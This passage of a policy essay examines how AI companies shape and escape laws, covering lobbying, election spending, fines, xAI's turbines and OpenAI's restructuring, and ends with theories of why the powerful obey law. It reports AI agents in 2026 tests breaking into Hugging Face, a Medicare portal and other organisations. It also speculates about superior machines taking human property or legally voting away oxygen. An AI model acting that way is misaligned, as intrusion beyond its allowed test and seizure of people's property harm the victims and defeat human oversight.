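They then got part of what they wanted from the president. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws he disliked. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though Birhane and colleagues describe this one as banning state regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Whether Congress should override the states was still in dispute at the November 2026 elections, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees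 spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Companies did better in Brussels. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The European Commission refused that week, then proposed a delay in November. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin for high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, estimated that the technology industry spent €151 million a year on EU lobbying, again on all subjects combined.

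Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the law. But the official standards for complying with it were not ready, and a competent regulator might well have wanted more time even without lobbying. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent. They did not change the separate duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

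### Influence and control

An owner influences a law if its efforts change the chance of getting the result it wants, and controls the law if it gets that result whatever anyone else does. Suppose SB 1047 had a 40% chance of a veto without lobbying and a 70% chance with it. The companies would have had a great deal of influence but not control, because they could still have lost. A single veto proves little about their influence because nobody can observe how likely it was without lobbying.

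In the United States, companies have been better at stopping and weakening laws than at passing the ones they want. The arithmetic favours whoever wants nothing to happen. A bill typically has to get through a committee, two houses and a governor or president. If its opponents have only a 30% chance of stopping it at each of these four stages, its chance of becoming law is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

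or about one in four. The opponents would lose most of the individual contests and still kill the bill three times out of four.

Pre-empting state AI laws is harder for the companies than blocking a bill, because Congress has to pass a law. That may be why they could help defeat SB 1047 but could not get state laws pre-empted. The European delay is an exception, since it needed a new law and that law arrived just in time, but the Commission also wanted the change.

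The owners of AI may be able to bend the law just by blocking new laws. An owner that wants to build dangerous AI does not need a law permitting it if no law forbids it.

### The elections of November 2026

Since 2025 AI companies and investors have also tried to influence who writes the laws. The largest fund for candidates who favour light regulation is Leading the Future, whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It copied the cryptocurrency industry, which built a huge election fund in 2024 and used it against unfriendly candidates, as HR NEWS recounts in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, supports candidates who want stricter rules.

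When Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him to make an example of him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. But NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so spending alone does not explain his loss.

Despite the victory, the group also lost support from two donors. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned gift of the same amount after OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the AI funds changed tactics as the public turned against the industry. According to Sledge's figures, as relayed by HR NEWS, the two largest networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October but had put only 5% of their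 direct spending into closely contested general election races.

Their main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent about $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, and she lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First, which called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

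Leading the Future's higher win rate is very weak evidence that its money swayed elections, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Backing likely winners may get a donor a friendlier hearing afterwards, but Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

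*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links anger about data centres to several of the victories that gave Democrats control of Congress. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also describes a strong national swing to the Democrats, which would have defeated many Republicans regardless of who paid for their advertisements. HR NEWS adds that voters did not rank AI among their most important issues. It would be as rash to conclude from these results that AI money loses elections as it was to conclude from the Bores race that it wins them.

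The threat of campaign spending may influence legislators more than the spending itself. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent in Bores's district might decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in election results. But Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, will both enter Congress in January, so a cautious legislator also has examples of politicians who wrote AI legislation and still won.

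### When companies ask for regulation

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less keen on it in private.

Their experts gave several reasons why some companies ask for rules. Some executives may really be worried about safety. Others may want to embarrass a rival, or to make what they already do a legal requirement so that competitors have to pay for it too. SB 53 did roughly this for Anthropic, which had voluntarily published a safety policy two years earlier. The motives are compatible, because a company that spends money on safety has an honest reason not to want to lose business to one that spends nothing.

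Regulation can also protect large companies from small ones without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe far more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. If AI rules cost every developer $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $50 billion.

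David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. SB 53 is weak evidence for the charge, since most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which includes Anthropic but not start-ups. A licensing agency like the one Altman proposed would deserve more suspicion, because it could refuse to license a newcomer.

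Ball doubts that technology companies are the main danger. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that they have seldom lobbied for legal barriers against competitors, and that an AI regulator would also hear from teachers, doctors, lawyers and everyone else whose work AI threatens. He expects these groups to use the regulator to protect their jobs rather than to prevent catastrophes. They might well slow AI down, but probably in hospitals and schools, where an intelligence explosion would not start.

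*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a broader case against haste. Lawmakers who know they don't understand a technology ask for advice from people who do, and in AI most of those people work for the companies. This is a good reason for governments to hire their own experts but a poor one for having no regulator, because without a regulator, companies that want to be left alone get their way without having to capture one.

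### Auditors, evaluators and the accord

If officials can't judge an AI system, they can require an outside audit. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over what the auditor finds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to thousands that later failed.

Two California bills took different approaches to private oversight of AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would then have had some protection from lawsuits by people their systems harmed. Developers would have had good reason to look for the least demanding certifier, and certifiers would have competed for their fees, so the rigor of certification would have depended largely on the state's willingness to withdraw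 its approval. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, standards for their independence and a way to report their misconduct. It would have made auditors who favored developers easier to identify, but it would not have required anyone to hire an auditor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside experts work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, and they might see more than an auditor who visits once a year. But a company that invites evaluators in can decide what they see and ask them to leave, whereas Hibbard's inspectors would have answered to the government.

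On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Twenty days earlier, OpenAI had called for compulsory national rules, so at least one company got less regulation than it had asked for. But OpenAI risked little by asking, because such rules would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who had just rejected them. National rules might also have replaced the state laws that many companies disliked.

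The companies may have preferred a voluntary accord, but Trump's own opinions are enough to explain why they got one. He could also arrange it in weeks, while a statute might have taken years. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that the voluntary promises companies made to President Biden in 2023 would determine what any later law contained. SB 53 partly supports this worry, since it requires companies to publish and follow safety plans much like those they had already promised to write. It also made those promises enforceable, and the next Congress could do the same for the audits in the accord if it had the votes.

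## How powerful owners escape laws already in force

Even if Congress made the accord's audits compulsory, the companies might still avoid them. Companies can escape a law without changing it, either by finding a gap in its wording or by accepting a penalty they expect to cost less than compliance.

### How technology opens gaps

In *Does Technology Require New Law?*, an essay based on a March 2001 talk, the economist David Friedman lists three ways technology upsets a legal rule. It can make the rule easier or harder to break or enforce, remove the facts that justified it, or make its categories obsolete.

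He takes most of his examples from copyright. Before 1891, American law gave British authors no copyright, yet some earned more in the United States than at home. A pirate had to set the whole book in type by hand, which gave the authorised publisher time to sell its own copies first. Photographic copying later removed that head start. By 2001 copyright law protected computer programs, but people copied them at home, and there was no practical way to stop them.

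Courts had also disagreed about whether a program stored in a chip was a "writing". Some judges held that it was a machine part, relying on an old decision about the paper rolls used in player pianos. Congress settled the question in 1980 by adding programs to the copyright statute.

A legislature could try to avoid gaps by writing very broad rules. Friedman points out that a single rule, to do whatever is most efficient, could arguably settle every case, but applying it would be expensive and nobody could predict the results. Precise rules are easier to obey and enforce, but a company can avoid them by keeping its conduct just outside what they cover.

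A company can lawfully evade a rule by staying just outside what it covers. Evasion becomes unlawful when the rule does cover the company and the company carries on anyway, relying on delay, secrecy or a small fine. It is often impossible to tell which is happening until a court decides what the rule covers.

### The price of a breach

The Extropian who called himself Reason thought that companies compared the harm they did with their victims' cost of suing. The economist Gary Becker had already applied similar arithmetic to lawbreaking in general. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and resources. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a breach pays when

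G > p × f

where G is the gain, p is the chance of suffering the penalty and f is the size of the penalty.

In Becker's model, a government can partly substitute larger fines for a higher probability, p, of catching an offender. Raising p means paying for more police officers and judges, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose. So a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, unless the law caps the fine.

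The European Union's AI Act does cap it. For a large developer of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover. On a turnover of €40 billion that comes to €1.2 billion, or about 11 days' sales. If the company puts its chance of paying the full fine at 25%, the expected cost is

0.25 × €1.2 billion = €300 million

A breach that brought in €500 million would leave the company €200 million better off on average, after fines. To deter the company, the European Commission would have to raise the chance of a full fine above 42%. If the breach brought in more than €1.2 billion, even a guaranteed full fine would not be enough.

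Delay makes the fine cheaper still. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money and delays payment for five years, the €1.2 billion fine costs it about €745 million in today's terms, and the expected cost of the breach falls to €186 million.

A company has to consider more than fines, because the Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Suppose that Europe provides a fifth of the company's sales, or €8 billion a year. A 5% chance of losing that market for a year would cost it €400 million in expected sales, which is more than the expected fine, though the company would also save some expenses. A judge can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, and the company can't pay to avoid obeying it.

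Becker's essay covers fines, prison and bans on working in an occupation. He converts each into the sum of money whose loss would hurt the offender equally, and notes that a prison sentence generally costs more to people who could earn more outside. A rich company can pay a fine and reward the manager who incurred it, but it cannot serve the manager's prison sentence. The AI Act does not let the Commission imprison anyone.

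A company with a bad reputation may also lose customers or staff, and officials may look harder at its next permit application. These losses are hard to include in the formula because nobody knows their size beforehand. The chance p is also difficult to handle because a company can spend money to lower it.

### Regulars in court

In 1974 the law professor Marc Galanter published "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead". In *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer call it perhaps the most influential article in the study of law and society. Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who go often. A pedestrian hit by a van is usually a one-shotter, and the van's insurer is a repeat player.

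The insurer knows the procedure and has lawyers ready. More importantly, it can "play for rules", which means caring more about the precedent than the current case. It can settle claims that might set a bad precedent for it and fight those that might set a good one. Over the years, the law may move in its favour without any new legislation.

Suppose an AI company faces 1,000 similar claims of $50,000 each, and each has a 50% chance of success. If winning the first case cut the others' chance of success to 40%, it would save the company about $5 million in expected payouts. The company could therefore sensibly spend $2 million fighting the first claim, while the claimant, who has only $50,000 at stake, could not sensibly spend that much.

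Evidence from the American federal appeals courts supports Galanter's pattern. Between 1925 and 1988, strong organisations that litigated often were much more likely to win there than occasional litigants with fewer resources. But frequent litigants also lose. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, so xAI had to obey it.

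xAI was more successful in Colorado, whose AI law aims to prevent discrimination. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026) describes how the two sides jointly asked the court to pause enforcement until xAI could argue for a longer suspension. The court agreed in April, which gave xAI a delay before it had won any argument about the law itself.

### xAI's power station on trailers

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI, installed gas turbines to power its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. At the first site it ran up to 35 turbines that the civil rights organisation NAACP said had no permits. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, the company later removed 20 of them and obtained permits for the other 15.

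The second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its turbines stand about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different state's regulator. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote to xAI that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", since each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and that they needed no air permit. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company started with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by the following June. By October 2026 it had 69.

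This is Friedman's third problem. A rule that treats mobile engines differently from power stations stops working well when owners put power stations on trailers.

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that such turbines did need permits. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the environmental law group Earthjustice, describes drone footage of the turbines running nearly two weeks later. The NAACP sued in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent it. Both are repeat players in court, so families near the plant did not have to face xAI's lawyers as one-time litigants.

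The NAACP asked for a penalty of $124,426 for each day of violation. If xAI ran the turbines from August 2025 until the end of July 2027 and the court counted one violation a day, the total would be

730 × $124,426 ≈ $91 million

xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, so the penalty would add less than half of 1% to its cost. A court might count several violations a day, which would multiply the total. Even so, the NAACP's request for an injunction is the greater threat, because it could turn off the power.

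The federal government took xAI's side. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) asked the court in June to let the government join the case and dismiss it. The department argued that the power to enforce federal law belongs to the executive, and that private citizens therefore may not continue a lawsuit the executive opposes. It also argued that the suit endangered national security. A Pentagon official declared that xAI's model Grok had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Mississippi's governor also wrote in support of the company.

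An AI owner usually has to persuade its regulator to leave it alone. In this case, the government was also a customer and had its own reason to keep the machines running. If the department's argument had succeeded, a company whose AI was useful enough to the armed forces could have broken pollution law for as long as the president approved.

Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on 19 October. She allowed the government to join but held that it could not end the case on its own. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her view that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state governments "decline to enforce" the Act. She treated the national security concerns as irrelevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

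On 30 October the judge refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she concluded the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, because they could not propel themselves and nobody meant to move them while they were working.

The state regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. It had already let xAI run some of the turbines five months past their 12-month limit because the permanent turbines were late. Brown had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop while the case continued. Setty (2026) reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the government asked her on 30 November to let it appeal.

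Whether xAI used a lawful gap depends on the date. In the summer of 2025 it had a good case, since the responsible regulator had told it in writing that the gap existed. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* notes that Brown accepted that the company had received adequate notice of the state's position, though she was not obliged to agree with that position. From January 2026 xAI was relying on one regulator's opinion against another's. If it keeps running the turbines after the October ruling, it will be relying mainly on how long courts take, which looks much more like unlawful evasion, though no court has yet found it liable.

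Mississippi's rules on water pollution had no such gap. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that the same regulator that had excused the turbines accuses an xAI subsidiary of starting to build on about 30 acres before receiving the permits it had applied for. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day. xAI told investors that it was cooperating and might have to pay as much as $6.1 million, about 0.03% of the $20 billion. Becker's formula would predict the alleged conduct, though the company may simply have been careless.

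Law did change what xAI built. The company says that by July 2027 it will remove all 69 temporary turbines and rely on a permanent plant, for which it received a permit in March 2026. By then it will have had almost two years of electricity from turbines that, on Brown's reading, needed permits from the start. In a race to build AI, those two years may be worth far more than the penalty. Neighbours will have breathed the exhaust, and some have sued separately for nuisance and negligence. Their lawyers call xAI's talk of jobs and national security "a sideshow", according to MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026).

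### OpenAI and its charity

OpenAI asked for permission first. Charity law required the original non-profit to use its assets for its stated purpose of making advanced AI benefit humanity. State attorneys general enforce that duty for the public. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI had incorporated there, and California's because it operated there.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would have given up control of the business in return for shares. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided that the non-profit would keep control. In October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares.

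Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose this, on conditions. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The company must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to the arrangement.

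In one of the better examples of law binding an AI company, two state officials used rules much older than computers to help stop one of the world's most valuable start-ups from taking control away from its non-profit. They acted before the change took effect, so nobody had to wait years for a judgment.

The investors also gained a great deal. The old structure capped each investor's profit and gave anything above the caps to OpenAI's non-profit, so if a singularity had made OpenAI enormously rich, most of the gains would have gone to a charity. The new structure has no caps. Suppose OpenAI had $10 trillion to distribute, and the old caps would have allowed investors and employees $1 trillion. The non-profit would have received the other $9 trillion. Under the new structure, its 26% stake would give it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever came from a right to extra shares if the company's value rose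 more than tenfold over 15 years.

Nobody has proved that this was unlawful. Charity law lets a non-profit exchange its assets for something of fair value, and OpenAI negotiated the exchange with the officials responsible for checking it. But fair value depended on the chance that OpenAI would build something worth trillions, and accountants had no established figure for that chance.

The conditions also rely on people who may not want to use them. When the new structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. A director who had voted on the company's board to release a model would have had to go against that vote to stop the release as a foundation director.

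Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original promises, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. Donors often have trouble bringing such cases because the law normally leaves them to attorneys general. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the suit went on. Her decision followed many filings, and Law360's list includes a brief from Jennings, a motion to dismiss from California's attorney general and a statement of interest from the federal government.

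OpenAI countersued Musk. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025) reports that the judge let OpenAI pursue a claim that Musk had harassed it for years to help xAI. Musk's motives do not settle whether his complaint was right. But few people besides a competitor could have paid for such a case, and a competitor may be satisfied with a result that damages OpenAI without helping the public.

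In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had kept its promises. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal. Lawsuits have time limits because memories fade and people need to know whether they can still be sued, but a company can also escape a lawsuit by waiting for the limit to pass.

### When an AI agent breaks in

Also in 2026, AI agents under test broke into other people's computers. The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Australian Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

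A person who breaks into a computer might go to prison. If an AI agent leaves its test and does the same, prosecutors cannot charge the agent, because it is not a person in law. The developer can say it meant the agent to stay inside the test. This matters because the main American law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally punishes people who enter a computer intentionally and without permission. The basic Australian offence also requires intent, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

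Friedman anticipated part of this difficulty. He asked which of many identical copies of a program would be guilty of its crimes, and considered that the law might ignore AI systems and deal only with the people behind them. That approach works when somebody told the system to break in, but if nobody did, there may be no person who is guilty of the break-in.

The early official responses in the United States were inquiries, not criminal charges, fines or lawsuits. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, though Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

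The commission's broadest power is to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can compel a company to hand over documents, so the law already gives it some power over the developers. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so the fine in Becker's formula is usually zero for that offence. It has to obtain an order first, and may then seek a fine if the company breaks it.

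This gap exists because legislators in 1986 assumed that someone intended every intrusion, and the companies do not seem to have looked for it. Victims can still sue for negligence, which does not require proof of intent. Each incident that a developer admits will make it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

New AI laws have gaps of their own. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody must be reported only if it qualifies on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a developer fails to report a qualifying incident, the state can seek up to $1 million, which is about 13 minutes of sales for a company that sells $40 billion a year.

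## Why powerful people obey the law at all

Powerful companies and governments obey most laws most of the time. A fine worth 13 minutes of sales can't be the main reason a company does so, and a government has even less to fear from fines because it would be paying itself. Premise 4 of the owners argument is that whatever has made them obey so far will stop working. To judge that premise, we need to know what has made them obey.

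### Law as the will of the stronger

In Plato's *Republic*, from about 375 BC, a teacher named Thrasymachus claims that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. He explains that every government, whether a democracy or a tyranny, makes laws that serve its own interests and punishes anyone who breaks them. If he is right, rulers obey the law because they wrote it to suit themselves.

Socrates answers that rulers make mistakes, so a law can harm the people who made it. Thrasymachus replies that a ruler who makes a mistake is not, at that moment, really a ruler. That protects his definition but ignores actual rulers, who often regret their own laws. Socrates does better when he points out that even a gang of thieves needs some justice among its members, because thieves who rob one another cannot carry out a robbery together. The strong may therefore want rules even when nobody can force rules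 on them, although the thieves' justice toward one another does not help the people they rob.

The historian E. P. Thompson gave a fuller reply in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975). As a Marxist, he expected law to serve the ruling class, and he studied a brutal example, the Black Act of 1723, which created dozens of capital offences in England, such as hunting deer with a blackened face. He found that the landowners in power had used the law much as Thrasymachus would have predicted. But he concluded that law helps rulers only if other people think it is just, and that people won't think so for long unless it sometimes is just.

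Suppose a court hears 100 disputes between landlords and tenants. If the landlords win all 100, the tenants will stop going to court and may start burning barns. If the tenants win ten, the law has bound the landlords in those cases, and tenants have some reason to keep bringing their complaints to a judge. Thompson called the rule of law "an unqualified human good", which annoyed some of his allies. The legal historian Morton Horwitz objected in 1977 that it also lets shrewd and wealthy people turn legal forms to their own advantage. Both can be right, since a law that restrains landlords in ten cases can still favor them in the other 90.

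### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Thompson explains why rulers might accept an occasional defeat, but not what happens to those who refuse. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can rob one of two groups of citizens or leave both alone, and each group then decides whether to resist. If both resist, the ruler falls, but if only one does, the robbery succeeds and that group has wasted its effort.

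The numbers below follow the pattern of Weingast's payoffs. A ruler who respects the limits gets 1, and each group gets 8. Robbing B raises the ruler's payoff to 3 and cuts B's to 2, because robbery destroys wealth as well as moving it. Resisting costs a group 1, and a ruler who falls gets nothing. Once the ruler tries to rob B, the results are:

| | B gives in | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | Ruler 3, A 8, B 2 | Ruler 3, A 8, B 1 |
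| **A resists** | Ruler 3, A 7, B 2 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |

Whatever B does, Group A gets 8 if it stays out and 7 if it resists, so it stays out. B knows this and gives in, because resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. The ruler therefore robs B, although the two groups together could have stopped him.

A has a reason to help if the game repeats, because next year the ruler may rob A. Suppose that he picks his victim at random each year. Without cooperation, each group can expect an average of 5 a year. If each reliably defends the other, the ruler leaves both alone and each gets 8. By joining B, A pays 1 this year to protect an average of 3 in every later year. If d is the value A puts on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now, joining is worthwhile when

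3d / (1 − d) > 1

which is true whenever d is above 1/4. A group has to be very short-sighted to stay out.

But B has to believe that A will come. If q is the chance that A joins, B should resist this year only if

7q + 1(1 − q) > 2

or when q is above 1/6. The ruler makes a similar calculation. If r is the chance that both groups resist, robbing B is worth 3(1 − r) to him on average and leaving both alone is worth 1, so he holds back only when r is above 2/3.

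A shared rule raises both of those chances. Suppose the ruler imposes a special tax on B. A may do nothing because it thinks the tax is fair or expects B to pay without resisting. But if both groups have already agreed that no ruler may raise a tax without parliament's consent, A can see at once that the ruler has broken the rule, and B can expect A to see it. The rule can work without an army of its own because people can use it to decide when to act together.

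Weingast's main example was England in the 1680s. Charles II suppressed the Whigs with the Tories' support, but his brother James II then turned on the Tories as well. The two parties joined to remove James in 1688, and in the settlement that followed they wrote down what a king could not do.

Weingast also showed how a ruler can escape these limits by sharing what he takes. If he takes 3 from B and gives half to A, he keeps 1.5 and A has 9.5. Both do better than they would under the limits, and the arrangement can last as long as A stays loyal. Citizens can restrain a ruler if they agree on a rule, but they may never unite against him if he can buy off one group.

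### What rulers need from other people

The legal theorist Stephen Holmes asked in *Lineages of the Rule of Law* (2003) why people with guns obey people without them. He argued that rulers accept legal limits because they need help they cannot easily get by force. Frightened taxpayers hide their money, conscripts who hate their officers fight badly, and officials who may go to prison for reporting bad news report only good news.

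A king who can cancel his debts whenever he likes will struggle to find lenders, which gives him a reason to accept legal limits. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Weingast and the economist Douglass North reported that the English government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million nine years later. They thought people lent so much more because parliament could now stop the king from refusing to repay them. But a war with France also made the government want to borrow, and other historians doubt that the new constitution mattered so much.

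Holmes's theory predicts that law will protect people unequally. A king who needs merchants' loans has good reason to give merchants reliable courts. He has less reason to give them to peasants, who can't easily move their fields or refuse to grow food. People with something to withhold get their rights first, and others may have to wait until somebody needs them as soldiers, workers or voters. By the same logic, the owners of AI would keep the laws that protect people they needed, but not necessarily the laws that protect everyone else.

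### Hanson's case for sharing a law with machines

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied related reasoning to machines in *Prefer Law to Values*, an October 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote it after a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important to give future robots the right values. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the post among the main pieces in Hanson's long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

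Hanson thought people should choose robots the way they would choose a new country if they had to leave their own. They would want neighbours they could trade with and a law that kept theft and violence in check. Few would look for a nation of stupid, sickly people in order to feel superior, or study surveys of what the inhabitants believed.

He divided the future into two eras. In the first, robots are not vastly more capable than people, and people should want them to be productive partners. If robots get what they want mainly by trading, it hardly matters what they want, just as it hardly matters whether a baker spends his profits on opera or fishing. The most important thing is a law that both sides accept as a good enough way to settle disputes, so that robots do not turn to theft or revolution.

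Later, when robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell. Hanson compared their position to that of retirees choosing a country, who need their neighbours to respect their savings, not to hire them. In the passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he said this respect depends on robots using the same law with people as they use to keep the peace among themselves. Robots that traded with one another would need property and contracts, as Socrates's thieves needed honesty, and the same rules could protect people.

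Machines might respect human property even if they could take it. Suppose they make the economy 1,000 times larger and people own only 1% of it. People would still have ten times as much as the whole world has today. The machines, already owning the other 99%, would become only about 1% richer by taking people's share. They would end up poorer if the theft made them distrust one another's contracts and that distrust cost them more than 1% of their wealth.

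The temptation would be much greater earlier. If people still owned half of everything when machines became strong enough to take it, a successful theft would double the machines' wealth. Hanson's law would therefore have to survive a period when people still owned a lot but were too weak to defend it.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that designers should think hard about the values of machines that might start an intelligence explosion. Hanson replied in *Chalmers Reply #2*, also on Overcoming Bias, that trying to prove no later generation could ever hold unwelcome values would require extremely strict controls. He thought it easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under contract, to preserve particular loyalties. A family trust that pays grandchildren only while they look after the family farm works somewhat like this. In *Meet the New Conflict, Same as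 the Old Conflict* (2012), Hanson added that the conflicts Chalmers described are common between generations.

### Whether machines would keep people inside the law

In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers doubted that the comparison with generations would hold, because the gap in power would be much larger. People might have too little to offer the machines to make the contract worth keeping, and the machines might have no reason to respect a human legal system. Whether they did would depend on what they wanted, so Hanson could not avoid the subject of values.

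The retirement comparison has a similar weakness. Young people let the old keep their savings partly because they expect to be old themselves, and partly because the old vote. The first reason doesn't apply to machines, since they won't become human.

Machines could also keep property law for one another and exclude people from it. Rulers have denied groups the law's protection before. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Within seven years the army had forced the Cherokee west, and thousands died. American merchants kept trusting one another's contracts because they knew they would not be treated as the Cherokee were.

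Weingast's game can show where the disagreement lies, with the strongest machines as the ruler and the weaker machines and humans as the two groups of subjects. The weaker machines might defend people's property for fear of being next, since a machine that is advanced this year may be obsolete in three. But in the game, one group also defends the other because the other can help it later. If people could add nothing to the machines' defence, the weaker machines would defend them only if robbing people made robbing weaker machines more likely. That depends on whether the machines see the law as protecting all owners or only machines.

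Past elites also discarded rights that earlier generations had promised to respect. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked why machines should honour retirement contracts when rising middle classes had thrown out feudal rules and contracts and voters had outlawed slavery. Some of those changes were plainly just, but they show that even centuries-old rights can disappear. They also fit Holmes's theory. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, it paid £20 million in compensation to the slave owners, who had influence in parliament, and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

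Machines might not need to break the law to harm people. In another comment on the same blog, 100 trillion AI systems vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. They outnumber ten billion people by 10,000 to one. They offer to subsidise the people already alive, but anyone born later must buy oxygen at the market price. The vote is legal, and no machine steals anything. Inflation of 50% a month could do similar harm. Prices would rise about 130-fold in a year, which would wipe out almost all cash savings but do less damage to savings in land or shares.

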